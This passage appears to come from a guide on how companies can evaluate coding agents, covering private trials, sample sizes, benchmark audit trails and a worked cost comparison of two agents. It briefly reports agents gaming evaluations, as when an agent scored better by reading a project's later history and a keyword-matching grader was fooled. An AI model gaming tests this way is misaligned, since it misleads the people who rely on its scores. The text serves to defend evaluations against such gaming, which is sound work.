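Some evidence suggests that results from other people's projects don't carry over well. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' proposed changes took to resolve. The variation between projects was larger for agents than for human programmers. The paper adds that nobody has tested whether a local trial predicts an agent's later performance better than a benchmark score does. A local trial does at least use the team's own languages, tools and rules.

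Recent changes that the company's developers have merged are a good source of tasks, provided that the code has never been public. The buyer should draw them at random from the kind of work the agent will do. As Jarmak points out, merged changes leave out abandoned work and emergencies, and choosing only changes with tests favours the best-tested parts of the code. A few hand-written tasks can fill these gaps.

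For each task, the agent gets the code as it stood before the change and a description of what the developer knew then. It must not be able to read the later history. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* reports that Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th in a ranking after the company blocked access to the project's history. Superconductor promotes this kind of testing, but Cursor measured the same risk on public benchmarks.

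The graders need testing too. The original human change should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Jarmak tried an agent that only repeated the instructions, and one grader gave the agent full marks because the grader checked for words that appeared in the prompt.

Both agents should attempt every task, in random order and under the same conditions. Developers shouldn't choose which tasks to include. For a study of whether AI speeds up programmers, some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work, and METR believes the raw data therefore understated the benefit of AI (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

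Reviewers should see the patches without the agents' names, mixed with some past human changes as a control. METR (2025) used a useful checklist for an earlier study. It covers whether the patch does the main job, has adequate tests and documentation, follows the formatting rules, and has any other fault that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. Reviewers should also note how many minutes they spent, including time on patches they rejected. The trial can then report

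cost per accepted change = (cost of all runs + cost of all review time) / number of accepted changes

An agent with cheap runs can be expensive by this measure if developers spend a long time rejecting its work.

Some faults appear only after a change has been accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked 37,623 changes proposed by five coding agents in public projects. Developers later reversed 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. GitHub Copilot's changes drew the most human reviews and requests for corrections. These figures can't be used to rank the agents, because developers may have given them different work, and the data end in July 2025. The findings do suggest that a company should keep counting reversals for a few months after a trial.

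### How many tasks a trial needs

The number depends on the smallest edge worth finding and on how often the two agents get different results. Let d be the edge and q the share of tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds. With a 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the edge if it is real, a paired test needs roughly

n = ( 1.96 √q + 0.84 √(q − d²) )² / d²

tasks.

| Edge to detect | Tasks on which the agents differ | Tasks needed |
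|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | about 625 |
| 10 points | 25% | about 195 |
| 15 points | 25% | about 85 |
| 20 points | 30% | about 57 |

The exact McNemar test needs a few more tasks. A pilot with 20 or 30 tasks gives a rough value for q and usually exposes broken tasks. Few teams can prepare 625 tasks, so a private trial is a poor way to detect a 5-point difference. A team with 57 tasks will probably detect only a very large difference.

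If the team adjusts its prompts or settings during the trial, it should do so on separate tasks. Otherwise the agent that received more adjustment gains an advantage that may not last.

### Real-SWE and its ten tasks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, run on private codebases that the company licensed from working businesses. Eight agents, most of them in their makers' own harnesses, attempted each of ten tasks eight times, for 640 runs.

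One task is to repair a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a price from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of which business they buy from. The agent has to find out how the existing code represents these rules, then file each settled sale with the tax service.

| Agent | Tasks solved, average of eight runs |
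|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 in Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 16.2% |

The four models from the September launches rank here in almost the reverse of their DeepSWE order. Fable 5.1, which was last of the four on DeepSWE, is now first, and Muse Spark has dropped from first to last. This fits the independent indices that placed Fable 5.1 ahead.

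Ten tasks are too few to rank the agents. Always solving one particular task, rather than never solving it, adds 10 points to an agent's score, and the top three agents are within 7.6 points of each other. If the tasks' difficulty is spread as evenly as in Miller's example, each score has a margin of error of about 20 points.

Outsiders can't check Real-SWE's private tasks or tell how typical the chosen companies are. The benchmark is most useful as a demonstration that current agents fail most attempts at a certain kind of business task, and as a design that a company could copy with more tasks of its own.

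### Is an audit trail worth requiring?

Under Ganhotra's rule of no leaderboard without an audit trail, any published score would need evidence of the benchmark's quality. The trail would include the review records and leak checks described earlier, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Companies would have to include it wherever they used the score. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around that score, without learning that the benchmark's makers had disowned it.

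With such a trail, outsiders could have checked OpenAI's two audits and seen how much of a model's lead depended on memorised tasks.

The rule would also cost money. Reviewing a benchmark the size of SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $73,000, and checking new results would add a much smaller cost. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of conversations between users and coding agents, takes about one working day to check each batch of results. People read the records and add rules for new kinds of failure, and an AI agent then applies a 13-point checklist. A flagged problem cancels a score only if it changed the verdict.

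AI is making audits cheaper. OpenAI says that better models have made faults in evaluations easier to detect than they were a short time ago. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that inspects tasks one by one for missing instructions, hidden software requirements and weak grading. Even so, a strict rule would be easier for large AI companies to meet than for a university group, and could leave those companies in charge of more of the tests.

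An audit can also miss problems, as the original review of SWE-bench Verified did. A published audit trail lets other people find what the first reviewers missed. That is a stronger reason for the rule than expecting audited benchmarks to be sound.

The hardest objection is that, for private tasks, publishing a verdict such as "the tests require a function called `get_annotation`" gives away part of the answer. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes keeping the questions, answers and pass marks secret while publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal is modelled on the SAT, the American college admission test, whose questions stay confidential while the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

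This settles only part of the conflict, because outsiders still have to trust the maker that the individual tasks are fair. A maker could let an outside auditor inspect the tasks in confidence, then publish the auditor's verdicts once it retires the tasks. Truong and colleagues also note that testing a commercial model usually means sending it the questions, which its owner could log. A private benchmark may therefore be visible to the companies whose models it ranks. A vendor could also log a buyer's code during the buyer's own trial, so the contract should forbid the vendor from keeping the code or training on it.

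Ganhotra's rule is reasonable for any score that a company uses to sell a model. Buyers can't apply it so strictly, because few benchmarks would pass. They can give less weight to a benchmark without a trail and avoid using it to choose between closely matched models.

### One choice from start to finish

A hypothetical company has 200 developers who use a coding agent called Heron to fix bugs and add small features, and who review every patch. It is considering a newer agent, Kestrel. Retraining and setup would cost $100,000, and the company expects to accept about 20,000 agent-written changes a year, so Kestrel must save at least $5 per accepted change to pay for itself in the first year. The company defines each variant as the model running in its maker's harness at the default effort.

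Before looking up any scores, the company chooses four benchmarks by different authors and weights them by how its developers spend their time. One benchmark is private, all four have published audits, and no agent scores above 75% on any of them. The company accepts only results that one independent tester produced under the same conditions.

| Benchmark | Weight | Heron | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
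| Changes to private projects | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Bug repair | 30% | 58% | 61% |
| Command line | 20% | 62% | 52% |
| Questions about code | 10% | 47% | missing |

Kestrel's only published score on the fourth benchmark comes from its maker and was measured at maximum effort, so the company leaves the cell blank. On the other three benchmarks, with their weights scaled up to total 100%, Kestrel leads by 54.1% to 52.7%. With the fourth benchmark included, Kestrel would fall behind only if it scored below 34% on it.

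That lead disappears in the next checks. Heron leads by 2.2 points without the private benchmark and by 0.3 with equal weights on the three complete benchmarks. The company treats the public evidence as a tie and plans a trial.

On eight of the 32 tasks in a pilot (25%), exactly one agent succeeds. Based on the pilot's costs, one agent's success rate would have to be about 10 percentage points higher than the other's to save $5 per change, so the trial needs about 195 tasks to detect that difference. The company prepares 200 tasks from recent unpublished changes, removes the later history, and confirms that the human solutions pass and that an agent that does nothing fails.

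Each agent attempts every task once. Developers review the patches that pass the tests, without knowing which agent wrote them. The patches they review include 30 past human changes. They accept 24 of these, so even an excellent agent would probably fall well short of 100%.

| | Heron | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 130 | 140 |
| Accepted changes | 95 (47.5%) | 111 (55.5%) |
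| Cost of 200 runs | $240 | $420 |
| Average review time per patch | 14 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Total review cost, at $90 an hour | $2,730 | $2,310 |
| Cost per accepted change | $31.26 | $24.59 |

The developers accepted only Kestrel's patch on 33 tasks and only Heron's on 17. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.033, and the 95% interval for Kestrel's 8-point lead runs from 1.2 to 14.8 points. Kestrel's runs cost 75% more than Heron's, but each accepted change costs $6.67 less because developers spend less time reviewing.

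To see how certain the saving is, the company draws 200 tasks at random from the trial, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the saving. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results run from about $2 to $11. The best estimate is above the $5 target, but the true saving could be below it. The company switches one department first and counts how many of Kestrel's changes developers later reverse.

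Runs and reviews cost $5,700, and preparing the tasks took 200 hours, which cost another $18,000. The expected saving of about $133,000 a year justifies a trial of that size. A company with a tenth of the volume would save about $13,000 a year, less than the trial cost, and would do better to treat the public scores as a tie and stay with Heron.
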